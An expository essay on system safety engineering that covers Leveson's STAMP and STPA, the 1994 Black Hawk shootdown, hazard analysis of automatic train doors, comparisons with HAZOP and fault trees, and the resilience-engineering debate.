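Leveson first tried to improve the chain-of-events model. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes a version with two extra levels. For a car that skids into a tree, the bottom level contains the events, the next contains conditions such as a wet road, and the top contains weaknesses in organisations or society that allowed those conditions. When she tried this version on eight aerospace accidents, it made omissions and biases easier to notice. But it gave investigators little help in choosing which events and conditions to include, so she looked for a different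 starting point.

### Constraints, controllers and process models

STAMP starts from safety constraints, limits on behaviour that keep a system out of a hazardous state. They apply to the system as a whole, because safety depends on how its parts interact. In the English batch reactor described earlier, the temperature had to stay below a certain level. The engineers had chosen to cool the reactor with a condenser, so water had to flow through the condenser whenever catalyst entered the reactor. They had also used a computer to control the valves, so its program had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

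A constraint can easily be slightly wrong. Leveson's wording of this one requires water to be flowing, but a trickle was flowing when the reactor overheated. A useful constraint would have to specify how much water must flow. Constraints can also conflict. Train doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, yet they must open anywhere in an emergency.

Passive controls enforce a constraint by their presence. On old railways, a weight pulled the signal arm to "stop" if its cable broke. Similarly, a mechanical interlock on the reactor could have kept the catalyst valve shut until the water valve was open. An active control has to detect a problem, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before harm occurs. Engineers often have good reasons to prefer active controls, such as lower weight or greater flexibility, but these controls can fail in more ways.

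People and organisations enforce constraints too. STAMP arranges these controllers in a hierarchy like Rasmussen's, with constraints passing down and reports coming back up. Unlike Rasmussen's, it has one branch for developing a system and another for operating it. Both branches run from the legislature down to company management. The development branch continues through project managers to designers and testers, and the operating branch continues through operations managers to human operators, automatic controllers and the machine.

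The two branches also have to communicate. Engineers who designed the procedure for programming pacemakers assumed that the patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office. When doctors later began to fit pacemakers in children, someone had to tell the engineers and recheck the original safety analysis.

Every controller in the hierarchy acts on a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current temperature and the desired one. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well staff maintain the safety equipment, how much training they have had and whether they follow the rules. A process model can be wrong, as when the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed the bow doors were closed when they were actually open.

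### Round one control loop

Suppose an operator at a town's waterworks adds chlorine to kill bacteria, measures how much chlorine remains in the water and adjusts the dose. This loop can fail in several places.

The goal may be wrong. If the town has switched from a deep, clean well to a shallow one, an operator who meets the old target exactly may add too little chlorine. Engineers made a similar mistake when they reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket in the Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory and was lost shortly after launch.

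The process model may be wrong or out of date, for example because the operator does not know that heavy rain has washed manure into the well. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart labelled it R, so one of them typed R into the flight computer. The computer used R for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed.

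Equipment may not carry out a command, as when an operator turns up the dose but a blocked pump delivers nothing. False feedback makes this worse, as it did in an Air Force system that *Engineering a Safer World* describes. An operator sent a command to open a relief valve, and two lights seemed to confirm that it had opened, but they showed only that the valve had electrical power. The valve was still shut, the operator saw no reason to open the backup valve, and there was an explosion.

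Feedback may also come too late. A chlorine reading gives quick but only indirect evidence of contamination, and people keep drinking the water while a laboratory runs a more accurate test.

Finally, two controllers may give conflicting instructions. In 2002 two aircraft approached each other over southern Germany. The onboard collision-avoidance system gave one set of instructions, and the air traffic controller gave another. One pilot followed the system, the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. They would have stayed apart if both pilots had followed the same set of instructions.

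A control task can also go undone when several controllers share responsibility for it. The US lost a Milstar military satellite because of a typing error in data loaded into its launch rocket. Several groups were responsible for testing, and each assumed that another had tested the software with the actual data.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's model helps explain accidents in which every part meets its specification, such as that of the Mars Polar Lander. The constraint was that the spacecraft must not hit the surface with more than a certain force, and the software enforced it by running the descent engines until touchdown. The programmers took a signal from the legs to mean that the craft had landed. When the legs sent signals early, as they unfolded, the software's process model changed from "descending" to "landed" and the software shut off the engines.

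The specification can reasonably be called the part that failed, but testing the program against it would not have revealed the fault, and neither would testing the legs. Somebody had to consider the software and the legs together and ask what besides a landing could produce a landing signal. A rule that the software ignore signals from the legs while they unfolded might have saved the spacecraft.

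STAMP then requires an investigator to ask why nobody made this comparison. *Engineering a Safer World* points to a change in management that the accident report had criticised. Managers had moved from "oversight", supervising the work closely, to "insight", setting objectives and leaving the details to others. That can work, but only if managers get enough feedback to know whether their subordinates are meeting the objectives.

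### The Black Hawk accident as a failure of control

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the pilots were experienced, and a team of controllers was watching the area from an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar.

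The military knew about the danger of friendly fire and had set up many controls against it. Fighters were to stay above 10,000 feet and helicopters below 400. Fighters had to search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. Strict rules of engagement were meant to slow down any confrontation so that commanders could intervene. *Engineering a Safer World* examines what each controller was supposed to do and what each believed:

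| Controller | Task | Belief or missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Task force command | Coordinate Army and Air Force flights | Had apparently not updated its 1991 plan, and had not replaced a person who kept the two services in touch |
| AWACS surveillance officer | Identify and track aircraft | Thought she was responsible only for the area south of the no-fly zone |
| AWACS controller for the zone | Warn and direct aircraft in the zone | Thought the surveillance officer was also tracking aircraft there |
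| Black Hawk pilots | Follow the rules for flying in the zone | Thought the AWACS was tracking them; did not know that the zone had its own radio frequency and identification code |
| F-15 pilots | Search the zone and identify aircraft before firing | Did not know that helicopters had permission to enter before them |

The helicopters had entered the zone about an hour before the fighters and had reported to the AWACS. They then flew into a mountain valley and faded from the AWACS's radar. The surveillance officer put an arrow on her senior director's screen to mark where they had been, but the director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after a minute. When the lead F-15 pilot reported a radar contact, a controller told him that the AWACS had no radar contact there. After his next report, another controller confirmed a contact but did not say that it might be friendly.

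The pilots could not resolve this by talking to each other, because the F-15s had new radios that resisted jamming and the Black Hawks could not receive them in that mode. Fighter pilots had instructions to switch to an ordinary mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list left out the Black Hawk. The helicopters were also using the wrong identification code for the zone. This may not have mattered, because an Air Force task force later concluded that the F-15s should have received a reply whatever the code, and nobody has fully explained why they did not.

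The only remaining check was for the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side, and by his own account had three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each. He mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew. When he asked his wingman to confirm this, the wingman replied "Tally two", but later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. When investigators repeated the flight, their test pilots could not identify the Black Hawks or see the six American flags on each one.

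### The same accident as practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer, wrote a doctoral dissertation on the shootdown that later became a book. He attributed the accident to practical drift, in which a unit's local practice slowly moves away from the written procedure. Rules written for the worst case seem excessive on ordinary days, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong as long as the units rarely depend on one another. But when they suddenly have to, each expects the others to be following the written rules.

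The operation had run almost daily for nearly three years, long enough for this to happen. Helicopter crews made frequent trips to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq, so they were exempt from the rule about waiting for the fighters. They routinely kept the identification code they had used outside the zone, and said afterwards that nobody had told them this was wrong. On the day of the accident, the helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft flying to the zone, and an AWACS controller answered them on it.

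The organisers of the AWACS flights knew that practice had moved away from what crews learned in training, so they sent experienced staff on each new crew's first flight to explain how things were really done. Some of these staff were on board during the shootdown because it was the crew's first day. This helped newcomers fit in, but it could also pass on any bad habits their predecessors had developed.

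Snook's account explains why the gaps stayed hidden for so long. A helicopter with the wrong code returned safely every time, so its crew had no reason to change the code. Three years of safe flights also suggested to the people involved that somebody was tracking the helicopters, although the table above can make it seem obvious that nobody was.

Some of the faults did not come from drift. The radios were incompatible because the Army and the Air Force had updated their equipment at different times, not because of any unit's habits. Whoever wrote the list of aircraft types left out the Black Hawk. The command's plan is almost the reverse of Snook's pattern, because the mission changed and the plan stayed the same. Leveson's control structure is better at finding such faults because an analyst has to ask what each controller needs to know and who is supposed to provide that information.

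The difference is partly one of emphasis. Leveson used Snook's work as a source, and STAMP allows for controls that weaken over time. She uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for cases where one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it do not.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. Leveson's leads to compatible radios, a corrected list and one named person responsible for tracking helicopters. After the accident, the military fitted new radios to the Black Hawks and told fighter pilots to use the ordinary mode until that work was finished. It also ordered helicopter pilots to use the zone's code and listen to its frequency. If Snook is right, crews will start to depart from orders like these as soon as the orders become inconvenient and nobody checks. His account would therefore support regular checks of practice against procedure, and joint exercises in which fighter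 and helicopter crews learn how the others work.

Neither account fully explains the lead pilot's haste. Only seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shooting. The helicopters were slow, were flying away from the area where the refugees lived, and posed no threat to the F-15s. The rules of engagement required him to report an unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS and get guidance, but he did not wait for it. US government investigators mentioned a rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due to enter the zone minutes later and might have claimed the kill. Leveson discusses this possibility but holds that nobody can be certain of a person's motives.

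### Investigating with the model

CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is Leveson's procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. Investigators set out the events just before the loss, define the system and the hazard, and draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent that hazard. They analyse the physical process first and then work upwards, asking at each level what the controllers did and why it made sense to them. They also examine communication between controllers and how the structure changed over time, and they finish by recommending improvements.

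CAST does not look for a root cause or a culprit. The official investigation of the Black Hawk accident identified 130 contributing factors, but the military court-martialled only one person, the AWACS senior director, who was acquitted. Leveson concedes that her model will probably be of little use in lawsuits.

### How much information does it need?

A STAMP analysis needs a great deal of information and an analyst skilled enough to use it. Leveson argued in 2004 that thorough accident reports already contain the necessary information. She added that her team's STAMP analysis of an outbreak caused by contaminated water in Walkerton, Canada, had taken no more resources than another team's analysis using chains of events.

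The Black Hawk analysis weakens this reply. *Engineering a Safer World* says Leveson chose the case because the controversy and the books about it supplied most of the necessary information, and adds that the official report left out important causes. Few accidents get a 21-volume report, a government review and two books, as this one did. For a minor accident at a small company, an investigator may have to leave most of the upper levels blank.

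Leveson also reports that her models of the accidents she studied were more complete than the official accounts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because her team could start from the official findings and add to them. A fairer test would give two groups the same raw evidence and have only one group use Leveson's model.

### Does anyone control an organisation?

Placing a general above a pilot in a diagram, like a thermostat above a boiler, can suggest that the general has more control than is the case. Unlike a boiler, a pilot can decide that an order is impractical or compete with other pilots. The lead F-15 pilot acted as he did even though his commanders had given him a clear rule about reporting unidentified aircraft.

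Leveson argues that control need not be rigid. A company can set objectives and let its staff decide how to meet them, and culture and self-interest can also act as controls. One explanation of the 2009 financial crisis, for example, is that investment bankers took more risks after their banks sold shares to the public, because they then bore less of the danger themselves.

Counting anything that influences behaviour as a control makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, because an investigator can then describe any accident as a failure of control. Leveson originally presented STAMP as a hypothesis that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. The best evidence for it would therefore be that people who use it find dangerous flaws that others miss, preferably before an accident. Her hazard-analysis procedure, STPA, is meant to find flaws that early.

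### The dispute over probability

STAMP does not estimate how likely an accident is. Many engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the failures that could lead to a loss, estimate how often each occurs and combine the estimates. Leveson thinks this approach is a dead end for systems that rely on software, complicated human decisions and management.

Part of Leveson's argument is that failures that seem independent can share causes. At Bhopal, the refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber, the flare tower, the water spouts and several monitoring instruments were all out of operation at once. These failures had common causes in the way managers ran the plant, so an analyst who treated them as independent would have wrongly called the combination practically impossible.

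Engineers can allow for some dependence. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two relief valves fails to open once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both valves fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about once in 900. The correction makes a double failure eleven times as likely, but somebody has to know that the common cause exists and estimate how often it occurs.

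Leveson's stronger argument is that risk calculations leave out some of the most important causes. Analysts had assessed the risks of the Air Force system with the misleading lights extensively, and they were right that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had overlooked the wiring. Leveson adds that if they had noticed it, they should have rewired the lights instead of estimating a probability.

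She is right about the lights, because rewiring them is cheap. But many flaws are expensive to remove, and no organisation can remove them all. Suppose a waterworks can afford only one of two improvements. One would prevent an outbreak expected once every 50 years, and the other an outbreak expected once every 5,000 years. A control diagram would show both flaws but not how often each is expected to cause an outbreak. Leveson says her team found it easy to rank its recommendations by importance, but such a ranking depends on some judgement of how often each flaw will do harm. A written estimate at least lets other people check that judgement.

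Probabilities are most useful for parts that wear out and have good records, such as pumps, valves and jackscrews, and least useful for a new computer program or a reorganised management team, where an analyst may have to invent the figure. An engineer can reasonably use Leveson's model to search for ways that control could fail, then calculate probabilities only where data support them. The total will leave out some of the risk, so a low figure does not prove that the system is safe.

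## How a hazard analysis based on control works

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding flaws in how people and machines control a system, if possible before the system is built. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for commands that could lead to a hazard, and work out what could cause those commands.

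Automatic train doors are a good example because a command that is correct at a platform can kill someone a minute later. Leveson's co-author, the MIT engineer John Thomas, used them in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012).

### Losses, hazards and constraints

Analysts begin by asking everyone with a stake in the system what they could not accept losing. For the doors, Thomas lists three kinds of accident: someone falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or people cannot escape in an emergency. A railway could add late trains or a damaged reputation, because STPA works for any loss that matters to the people concerned. The accidents correspond to three hazards:

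- The doors open when the train is moving or is not at a platform.
- The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- Passengers and staff cannot get out during an emergency.

A broken door motor is a possible cause of a hazard, so it is not on the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas want each hazard to describe the whole system, because analysts who name a part this early tend to overlook other ways of reaching the same state. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because a hazard such as "the train is unsafe" does not specify what a designer should prevent.

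The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, for example "the doors must not close on a person in the doorway". They also write constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. If a door closes on someone, the train must detect this and must not move off. The constraints do not specify a solution, so an engineer can still choose between a light beam, a pressure-sensitive door edge and a guard on the platform.

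### Drawing the loop

In the simplest diagram, a computer called the door controller sends two commands, open and close, to the motor that moves the doors. Sensors report whether the doors are shut and whether anything is in the doorway. The controller also receives the train's speed, its position and any emergency signal.

A fuller diagram would put the driver above the controller, with a light that shows when every door is shut. The managers, who set the timetable and receive reports of delays and injuries, would be above the driver. The diagram would also include the depot, whose technicians adjust the sensors.

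Leveson and Thomas use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. If the door controller must keep the doors shut between stations, its process model has to include whether the train is moving, so something has to measure the train's speed. Analysts sometimes find a serious flaw at this stage. For example, a diagram of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* would have shown a captain responsible for sailing safely, but no feedback from the bow doors to the wheelhouse.

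An arrow in the diagram means only that one controller can send a command to another. Analysts examine in later steps whether the second controller will obey, which partly answers the complaint that such diagrams exaggerate how much control managers have.

### Finding the unsafe commands

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context if the surroundings are bad enough. Analysts go through four kinds for every command:

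| Kind of unsafe control action | Command to open | Command to close |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The train has stopped and is on fire | The train is about to leave |
| Given | The train is moving, or is standing away from a platform with no emergency | Someone is in the doorway, or people are still escaping |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Just before the train stops, or long after a fire alarm | Before the warning sound has finished, or after the train has started to move |
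| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The motor stops before the gap is wide enough to get through | The motor stops before the door has latched, or keeps pushing against someone |

The last row applies only if the motor runs for as long as the command lasts. If the controller sent separate commands to start and stop the motor, the same problems would count as timing errors.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. This is a claim about the categories, however, and analysts still have to think of the contexts. Thomas's 2012 report offers a way to do this systematically, which is to list the conditions in the controller's process model and go through every combination. Three yes-or-no conditions (whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency) give

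$$2^3 = 8$$

contexts. Opening the doors is hazardous in all four contexts where the train is moving, and when it is standing away from a platform with no emergency. Keeping them shut is hazardous in all four emergencies. In an emergency on a moving train, therefore, both choices are hazardous, whether or not the train is passing a platform.

No door controller can solve this problem, because the train has to stop first. The analysis therefore produces a requirement for a different part of the system. After an emergency signal, the driver or the brakes must stop the train somewhere people can get out. The analysis also shows that the first hazard needs an exception for a train that has stopped in an emergency.

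Analysts list an unsafe command even when a safeguard, such as a door edge that springs back when it touches someone, should prevent any harm. This makes the list longer, but the practice is wise if Rasmussen was right that people gradually neglect safeguards that seem redundant.

### Two causes of one command

In the last step, analysts work backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes. Suppose the controller commands the door to close while someone is in the doorway. The controller may have broken down, its program may be wrong, or another controller may have given it a bad order. Its process model may also be wrong, so that it registers the doorway as clear.

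A technical cause could be the position of a sensor. If a light beam crosses the doorway at knee height, a passenger who reaches in to hold the door will not break the beam. The sensor correctly reports an unbroken beam and the controller follows its program, but the door closes on the passenger's arm. The resulting design requirement is that the sensors must detect an arm at any height in the doorway.

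Suzuki (2025), in *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation*, found a similar danger in plans for Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, a high-speed line due to become partly automatic from about 2028. A passenger could be standing undetected between the train doors and the platform doors at departure, even if every component worked. Spoken instructions and signals could also conflict and delay the driver's response.

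The same command could have an organisational cause. Suppose the sensors are in the right place, but the doors reopen for every rucksack and make trains late. Managers get a report on delays every morning and hear about bruised arms only a few times a year, so they press the depot to reduce the delays. A technician sets the controller to ignore brief interruptions of the beam, and nobody tells the engineers who chose the original setting. The analysts could then require the software to reject any setting outside the range that engineers have tested. They could also require it to count how often each door meets an obstruction and to include that count in the managers' daily report.

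Analysts also look for ways a safe command might not be carried out correctly, as when ice holds a door open and a faulty switch indicates that it is closed.

A new requirement can create a new problem. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, describes a fleet whose door alarm was too short and whose doors closed too fast for some passengers. Engineers changed the software to lengthen the alarm and slow the doors. They tested the change on one train, then on up to ten, before applying it to the whole fleet. It solved both problems but made the doors less reliable, because some no longer had enough momentum to press the switch at the end of their travel. In the table's terms, the fix for closing too early made some doors stop too soon. Analysts who went through the table again after the change would have reached that entry but would have needed to know about the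 switch to see why it mattered.

### What the older methods start from

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. Analysts start from an unwanted event and work down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In an early example, a hot-water tank bursts if its relief valve fails to lift and either the temperature device, the controller or the gas valve also fails. If engineers know how often each part fails, they can calculate how often the tank will burst.

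The branches are hard to think of because the method provides no procedure for finding them. Thomas reproduces a fault tree for a system that warns air traffic controllers about collisions. The tree included a missing alert and an alert that the controller took to be false, but not an alert that the controller failed to notice.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each part in turn, list the ways it could fail and trace the consequences. The method is thorough for motors and switches, but it takes as much work for harmless failures as for dangerous ones, and it considers only one failure at a time. An engineer could complete such an analysis of the train doors without noticing the knee-high beam, because the beam did not fail.

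HAZOP (hazard and operability study) starts from what the designers intended. A team takes one section of a plant at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to what should happen there, so they discuss, for example, no flow or more pressure. The consultancy Primatech calls it the most commonly used method for analysing hazards in industrial processes. "Less alarm time" and "more closing speed" would have led a team directly to the problem with the British doors. Network Rail recommends using guide words. But if the designers intended the beam to be at knee height, its position is not a deviation, and a HAZOP team may overlook it.

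A careful analyst could think of the missing cause while using any of these methods, so the practical question is how much each one helps. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more. This is surprising because they also say that a control diagram does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread. On the DC-10, the control cables ran through a floor that could collapse onto them. An analyst looking at a diagram of commands and feedback would have had no particular reason to ask where the cables were.

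### A blind trial at a fertiliser plant

The best comparison so far is a 2022 trial, which Leveson describes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). The trial examined the system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. A qualified HAZOP team, led by people with decades of experience, had analysed this system before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because nobody had specified that a valve must cut off the seal gas supply when a unit called the methanator shut down automatically. The HAZOP had not identified this requirement.

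Experienced STPA analysts then studied the same system without knowing about the fire. They could ask questions, but the answers could draw only on material from before the plant opened. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. Only the STPA team found the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant made afterwards. It also identified missing logic in the automatic controls, conflicting commands and operators' wrong assumptions about the automation.

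The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. If "time" means the length of the study, STPA took under a quarter of the person-hours. Leveson gives neither the actual hours nor the number of causes that STPA found, so readers cannot tell how far the two lists of causes overlapped.

The STPA team found the causes of a real fire despite knowing the plant less well, which is impressive. But the comparison is biased towards STPA, because the HAZOP had already missed those causes when the STPA team began. Suppose each method finds 90% of dangerous flaws and misses the rest at random. In a study of only those accidents that a HAZOP failed to predict, STPA would predict 90% and HAZOP none. A study of only those accidents that STPA failed to predict would give the opposite result.

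The trial is therefore good evidence that STPA can find things a competent HAZOP misses, but weak evidence that STPA is the better method. A plant owner may need only the first conclusion. In the imaginary case, using both methods would leave 1% of the flaws undiscovered instead of 10%.

Many of the favourable results come from people with a stake in the method. Leveson (2003) judged an early STPA analysis "more comprehensive and complete" than a fault tree analysis. Thomas seems to have co-written the fertiliser trial, and he supervised Suzuki's thesis. Suzuki says only that traditional methods might overlook the dangers he found, which is a reasonable claim but not a test. There is some support from elsewhere. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if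 each function of a system went wrong, and concludes that STPA is the better choice.

Leveson says that very few scientific studies compare her method, STPA, with HAZOP. She complains that the published comparisons often use simple systems and compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners. Using beginners would make STPA look worse than it is, so the weaknesses in this research do not all favour her method.

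### Would another team find the same things?

Comparing two teams reveals little about their methods if the result depends mainly on who does the analysis. Thomas wrote in 2012 that people had been applying STPA ad hoc, without rigorous procedures. The rules for writing unsafe control actions are now quite strict, but the last step, building scenarios, still depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version of that step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

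The handbook gives one reason to expect some consistency between teams. They may disagree about whether a message is a command or feedback, but this usually makes little difference, because a team that doesn't examine it as a command will examine it as feedback in the next step. This protects against errors in drawing the diagram, but not against both teams overlooking something, such as a passenger's arm.

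A direct test would be to give several teams the same documents and compare their lists. This would also help with the problem that nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to mark an analysis against. Say that one team finds 40 causes, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of what the first one found. If it has also found half of everything there is to find, the total is

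$$\frac{40 \times 50}{20} = 100.$$

The teams have found 70 different causes between them, so an estimated 30 are still missing. The actual number missing is probably higher, because people with the same training are likely to overlook the same things.

Even a complete list prevents accidents only if somebody acts on it. The HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant had already recommended 436 actions, and any further action would compete with those for money and attention. To show that STPA reduces accidents, researchers would have to follow many similar systems designed with and without it, probably for years.

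Cost is easier to measure. Leveson reports that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once analysts have experience with it, but she says more comparisons with HAZOP are needed. Training adds to the cost, since Thomas (2024) says newcomers need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. But analysts can begin STPA before a detailed design exists, when changes are much cheaper. Suzuki did so for the Shinkansen several years before the new trains were due to run. Starting early keeps what Collingridge calls the control cost low.

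### Adoption

Leveson says engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry now use STPA widely, and that international standards for it exist. SAE International, which writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, has published a recommended practice for STPA. ISO 21448, a standard that covers automated driving functions, includes STPA as an example of a suitable method. Neither document requires it. Researchers have begun to try STPA on frontier AI systems, as Mylius (2025) does in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. STPA is less common in chemical plants, where companies already have HAZOP teams and regulators commonly accept their work.

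## Whether safety comes from design or from people's adaptation

An STPA team tries to foresee the dangerous states a system could reach, so that designers can rule them out. Since the early 2000s, researchers in the field of resilience engineering have argued that nobody can foresee enough of these states, and that systems stay safe largely because people adapt. The field's founders include Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who had worked with Rasmussen at Risø, and David Woods, an American who studies how people cope with complex machines. Leveson edited *Resilience Engineering* with both of them in 2006, but she later became one of Hollnagel's sharpest critics.

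### Why work usually goes well

Like Rasmussen, resilience engineers begin with the fact that people constantly adjust their work to changing conditions. Because people are short of time and information, these adjustments are approximate. Nearly all the adjustments work, but occasionally several coincide and somebody gets hurt.

Hollnagel therefore holds that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, investigators who study only the failure ignore 9,999 successes that could show how people make the task work. They may also ban a shortcut that preceded an accident without knowing that staff use it every day to prevent other accidents.

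Hollnagel calls the usual approach Safety-I. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013) says this approach defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. In his alternative, Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right. In *Resilient health care*, Braithwaite, Wears and Hollnagel complain that hospitals "find and fix" errors after they happen, although everyday care succeeds far more often than it fails.

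Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that every action a doctor takes is a gamble, because its outcome is uncertain. People notice this after a bad outcome but forget that the good outcomes came from gambles too. He says staff create safety from moment to moment, for example by moving scarce equipment to where they expect demand, or by keeping a way to retreat if a plan fails. Woods focuses on events that exceed anything an organisation prepared for. He calls the capacity to stretch to meet such events graceful extensibility, and describes systems that lack it as brittle, meaning that they fail suddenly.

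Dekker later developed similar ideas under the name Safety Differently. He wanted managers to ask workers what they need in order to do the job well, instead of treating them as a problem to control with more rules. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), a critique in *Safety Science*, groups his approach with Hollnagel's as "New-View", because supporters of both think aiming for an absence of danger and injuries is not enough.

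### Four abilities and a map of the work

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. A hospital ward facing a flu season responds by opening extra beds. It monitors how many beds are free and how tired the nurses are. It learns by comparing what staff did on good nights and bad ones, and it anticipates by asking what would happen if half the nurses caught flu in January. The abilities depend on one another. If a ward has no spare nurses, staff who count the beds carefully will notice a coming shortage but be able to do little about it.

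His method for studying everyday work is FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. Analysts divide the work into functions, meaning things that somebody or something has to do, and describe each by up to six aspects. Here is how they might describe one function, checking a patient's medicines before the patient goes home:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | The doctor's decision to discharge the patient |
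| Output | What it produces | A correct list of medicines |
| Precondition | What must be true first | Staff made an accurate list at admission |
| Resources | What it needs or uses up | A pharmacy technician |
| Control | What guides it | The hospital's protocol |
| Time | When it must happen | Before the patient leaves |

The output of one function becomes an aspect of another, so the functions form a network. Analysts then ask how each function varies (it may be late or incomplete) and how the variations could combine. Hollnagel took the word "resonance" from physics, where small pushes can build up a large swing.

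In *Enhancing team process improvement*, van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) used FRAM to compare protocols in Dutch hospitals with what staff did, which resilience engineers call work-as-imagined and work-as-done. On one ward, doctors had no fixed time for deciding who could go home, so nurses and technicians checked the medicines at the last minute. On another, staff sometimes skipped the admission check or did it badly, which left more to do at discharge. Nurses on three wards did not always feel able to explain the medicines and called in the pharmacy at short notice.

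Suppose that all three problems occur on one ward. Patients normally leave four hours after the doctor's decision, and the work takes an hour and a half, leaving two and a half hours to spare. If each problem adds an hour, staff can absorb any two. When all three occur on the same day, staff are half an hour short, and the nurse has to keep the patient waiting or hurry through the explanation. The figures are invented, but they show why a search for one serious failure might find nothing.

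### Leveson's reply

Leveson (2020) objects in *Safety III* that hardly anyone practises Safety-I. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee and prevent everything. Aircraft engineers spend most of their time making aircraft fly, and they analyse hazards before any crash has happened. She is particularly annoyed by Hollnagel's claim that studying everyday work reduces the need for large incident databases. American pilots and air traffic controllers have voluntarily reported incidents to one such database since 1976, and analysts have used the reports to find confusing cockpit designs, which manufacturers then changed.

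Her objection is stronger for aircraft than for hospitals. She concedes that workplace safety comes closest to Safety-I. She also concedes that much of the effort in healthcare has gone into investigations after the event, which is what Braithwaite and colleagues were complaining about.

She also finds "goes right" too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its production target every day while it poisons the river, and a hospital can raise its profits by employing fewer nurses. The objection holds even though Hollnagel presumably doesn't mean profits, because nobody can tell whether work went safely without first deciding which harms to avoid.

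Work that goes right may hide a hazard. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes a nurse who did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no patient had suffered. But this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told her, the usual handover between doctor and nurse did not mention it, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was. Everyone thought someone else was giving it. The same thing happened three times before investigators found these causes.

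Someone who had studied only the nurse's successful cases would have concluded that leaving out the drug was harmless. But the story also supports Hollnagel, because the nurse did what she had always done and only the circumstances had changed. A FRAM analyst who interviewed the doctors and nurses about the new operation might well have found that nobody was responsible for the drug. Someone drawing Leveson's control diagram would also have had to ask who was responsible for it.

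Leveson calls her approach Safety-III, though she says it is mostly an extension of what engineers have done since the 1950s. It uses STAMP and STPA, and its first aim is to remove dangerous states from the design so that nobody has to step in to correct them. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a feeding tube to a line meant for drugs or oxygen. Manufacturers can give each kind of tube a different connector, so that the wrong ones won't fit. If that costs too much, a hospital can write rules about connecting tubes, which will prevent some mistakes. The last resort is to help staff notice a wrong connection in time to undo it.

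Her best evidence for prevention is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The Navy used to lose a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. After the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, it began to certify and audit everything that keeps a submarine watertight or helps it recover from flooding, and by 2020 it had lost no submarines in the programme. This evidence is limited because it is a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may explain part of the change, and because flooding is an easy hazard to foresee.

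### How much can anyone foresee?

Hollnagel's argument depends on his claim that many systems are intractable. He calls a system intractable if people only partly understand how it works and it changes before anyone can finish describing it. His examples are financial markets and the response to a natural disaster, while he counts a suburban railway as tractable. Nobody can write complete instructions for an intractable system or a complete list of its hazards.

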